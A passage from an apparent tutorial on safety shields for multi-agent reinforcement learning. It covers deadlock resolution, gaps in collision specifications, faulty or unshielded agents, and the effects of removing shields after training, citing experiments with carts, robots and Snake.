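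These shields also need a more accurate model. A guarantee against collisions holds even if the model includes transitions that never happen, but the paper's guarantee of reaching a goal requires the exact set of possible transitions. Suppose the model wrongly allows a parked cart to roll back one cell. The shield then doesn't treat a blocked track as a dead end, since the cart might roll back and make room, so it lets cart 1 overshoot.

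### Resolving deadlocks as they form

Agents can also block each other even when there is enough room for both. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) simulates two robots that meet at a narrow doorway. Without a rule for such cases, both slow to a halt. The paper's method makes one robot slow down further while the other speeds up and goes through. A fixed right of way would also decide which robot goes first, but that robot might stop in the doorway and block the other.

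*Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) uses a path planner when robots appear deadlocked. The planner takes over the robots nearby if a robot and its neighbour are both slow and making no progress, or if a robot has not reached the next point on its route within a set time. All the other robots continue to follow their learned policies. The drawback is that the robots involved have to coordinate, which local shields were meant to make unnecessary. The planner's commands must also pass through the shield, or the safety guarantee no longer holds.

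Agents can also learn to resolve deadlocks. In *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging* (2024), safety filters, which correct unsafe actions much as shields do, are active from the start of training. The agents get stuck whenever a filter blocks the direct route, and must work with their neighbours to find a way round. This seems to get harder as space runs out. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports the fastest learning with two robots and a weaker effect with three, although the algorithm was tuned for two.

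*Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation* (2024) counted deadlocks in groups of up to 1,024 agents, treating an agent as deadlocked when its control input was close to zero. The average number of deadlocks rose with the number of agents. In a maze with 1,024 agents, the paper's method reduced this average by up to about 92 per cent compared with other methods, without making the agents less safe, but some agents still got stuck.

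### Collisions that the rule does not forbid

A rule against sharing a cell does not stop two robots from swapping cells, so Melcer and colleagues forbid crossings explicitly. A test that uses the shield's own definition of a collision, as Yang and Yoshida's does, cannot detect collisions that the definition omits.

Comparing the specification with a list of known problems can reveal gaps. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019), an overview of research on planning routes for many robots, lists five types of conflict: two robots share a cell, two swap cells, two use the same connection between cells, one enters a cell that another has just left, or several move round in a ring. Forbidding robots to enter a cell that another has just left also rules out swaps and rings, but it stops a row of robots from moving forward together, because each has to wait for the cell ahead to be empty. The overview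 notes that its list is incomplete.

A rule against shared cells and swaps can still allow collisions. Suppose two round robots are each 0.8 cells wide, and one moves right into a cell as the other moves up out of it. They never share a cell or swap places, but halfway through the step their centres are only about 0.71 cells apart, so they collide.

A program can find this gap by checking the robots' shapes between time steps. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) checks them at the midpoint of every move as well as in the cells. For the two round robots, there are only 300 cases to check (12 relative positions times 25 joint actions), because robots more than two moves apart cannot touch in the next step.

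Such a check finds only the kind of harm it tests for. In the two-player *Snake* experiments of Könighofer and colleagues, the specification forbade the learning snake to run into itself or the other snake, but allowed it to make the other snake crash. In one version, the agent received 100 points for winning, including by cutting the other snake off. All the policies trained with a shield learned to win that way instead of concentrating on eating apples. This is a legitimate tactic in *Snake*, and the researchers had meant to encourage it, but a car with the same kind of specification could learn to force other cars off the road. Designers therefore also need to watch what trained agents do and measure damage independently of the shield's specification.

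### When one cart has no shield

The shield does not filter the actions of human drivers or faulty robots, so these actions count as moves by the environment's player. If only cart 1 has a shield, there are no winning states. Even if both carts start at rest with a gap of 99, cart 2 can hit the parked cart 1 after 50 steps.

Agents have a better chance of making progress if they can move away from danger. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid in which an adversary tries to catch the learning agent, which is protected by a shield that allows no risk. The shield guards against the adversary's worst-case behavior, so the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning how to escape.

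The designer could install a buffer that keeps cart 2 out of part of the track, where cart 1 would be safe as long as the buffer holds. Without a buffer, the designer has to settle for a weaker specification, such as that cart 1 must never be moving when the carts collide. Cart 1 can enforce this alone, but it has to stay farther from cart 2. The table assumes that both carts have speed 1 and compares this shield with the earlier one that relied on cart 2's promise.

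| | Cart 2 keeps its promise | Cart 2 may do anything |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap at which cart 1 may hold speed 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Smallest gap at which cart 1 may accelerate to speed 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Guarantee | no collision | no collision while cart 1 is moving |

An agent that breaks its commitment is as dangerous as an unshielded one, because all agents act at the same time and the others can react only in the next step.

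Whether a fault is harmless depends on the specification. Cart 2's promise always allows it to brake, so if its computer fails and it brakes to a halt, it still keeps the promise. But in the car platoon of Adalat and colleagues, a gap of 20 or more is also a violation, so a car that stops can cause one.

To protect a team against any one faulty robot, the designer has to add to the model every move each robot could make if it were the faulty one. The shield must then leave each robot enough room to escape from any other, which may be impossible in a crowded warehouse.

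### Removing the shield after training

Agents trained under a shield may never learn which actions are dangerous. In the earlier Q-learning example, the estimates for the unsafe pairs of speeds in $(2,1,1)$ stay at 0 while those for the safe pairs fall below 0. If someone then removes the shield, the unsafe pairs have the highest estimates, so the carts crash the first time they reach this state.

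This table gives the number of wins in 1,000 games of *Snake* in the experiments of Könighofer and colleagues, for the agent that learned to cut off its opponent:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalties for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalties for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

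How the agent had trained hardly mattered when the shield was on. Without the shield, the penalties made up only part of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suspect this is because a penalty often applies to an action that might lead to a crash several steps later, which makes it harder for the agent to identify the danger. For a more cautious agent, however, the strict shield with penalties reduced violations considerably.

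The effect can be much stronger with several agents. Gadipudi and colleagues trained three simulated robots with momentum under a filter based on control barrier functions, then removed the filter because it needs every robot's state and intended action at every step. For 20 robots, the filter takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available, while the learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds on each robot.

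Robots trained with SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard learning algorithm, collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes once the filter was removed. The filter had replaced many different unsafe actions with the same safe one, so the algorithm overestimated how good the unsafe actions were. The robots had also seen few near-collisions, because the filter prevented them.

To solve the first problem, Gadipudi and colleagues used implicit Q-learning (IQL), which here learns only from the corrected actions that the robots carried out. To solve the second, they generated artificial states in which robots are about to collide, calculated what the filter would do there, and trained the policy to imitate it. They call this distillation. The table shows results without the filter, for the three robots and for 16 robots using the same policy:

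| Training | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

Distillation made the greatest difference. The full method, which combines distillation with IQL, had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes across six settings in which robots saw only their surroundings. This is strong evidence that collisions are rare, but even if the risk were the same in every episode, it could still be as high as 0.2 per cent per episode.

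Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that a policy setting the robots' velocities directly avoids collisions if it imitates the filter closely enough. The filter limits how fast a robot may approach an obstacle, depending on the remaining distance. If the policy never exceeds this limit by $\alpha\rho$ or more, the robot does not collide, where $\rho$ is the safety margin around the obstacle and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot may approach at a given distance. With a margin of 10 cm and $\alpha=2$ per second, the robot can exceed the limit by just under 0.2 m/s indefinitely without colliding.

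But as with other networks that imitate corrections, training reduces only the average error, so the guarantee only limits the probability of a collision. The guarantee also requires the samples to cover the states the robots actually reach. For robots with momentum, like those in the table, the error from using time steps can take up most of the margin, and the evidence for safety comes from the tests.

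Removing the shield gradually can also help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* trained single agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off or applied it less and less often while training continued. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over six tasks with 5,000 training episodes each:

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
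|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept | 0 | 0 |

Here, unlike in most of the *Snake* experiments, agents that had trained with a shield were safer once it was removed than agents that had never had one. One likely reason is that they kept learning after the removal, so they could experience the consequences of unsafe actions, which also means they caused some violations.

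The simplest solution is to keep the shield after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that agents then train on the same system they will later use, so they can learn to take the filter into account. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in both phases critical, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a single agent training under the least restrictive filter that prevents all violations can converge to the best safe policy. That result applies to the policy and filter together, and doesn't imply that the policy is safe without the filter.

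Removing the shield is guaranteed to be safe if the finished policy never chooses a blocked action in any state it can reach. For the two carts, a program can check this by comparing the policy with the shield's table in at most 891 states. The check is much harder for a neural network with a huge number of inputs, and testing is a poor substitute. Bastani trained a policy to balance a pole on a moving cart, and it was perfectly safe in tests without a shield. When he made the task last longer, the same policy almost always failed, while the shielded version remained safe.
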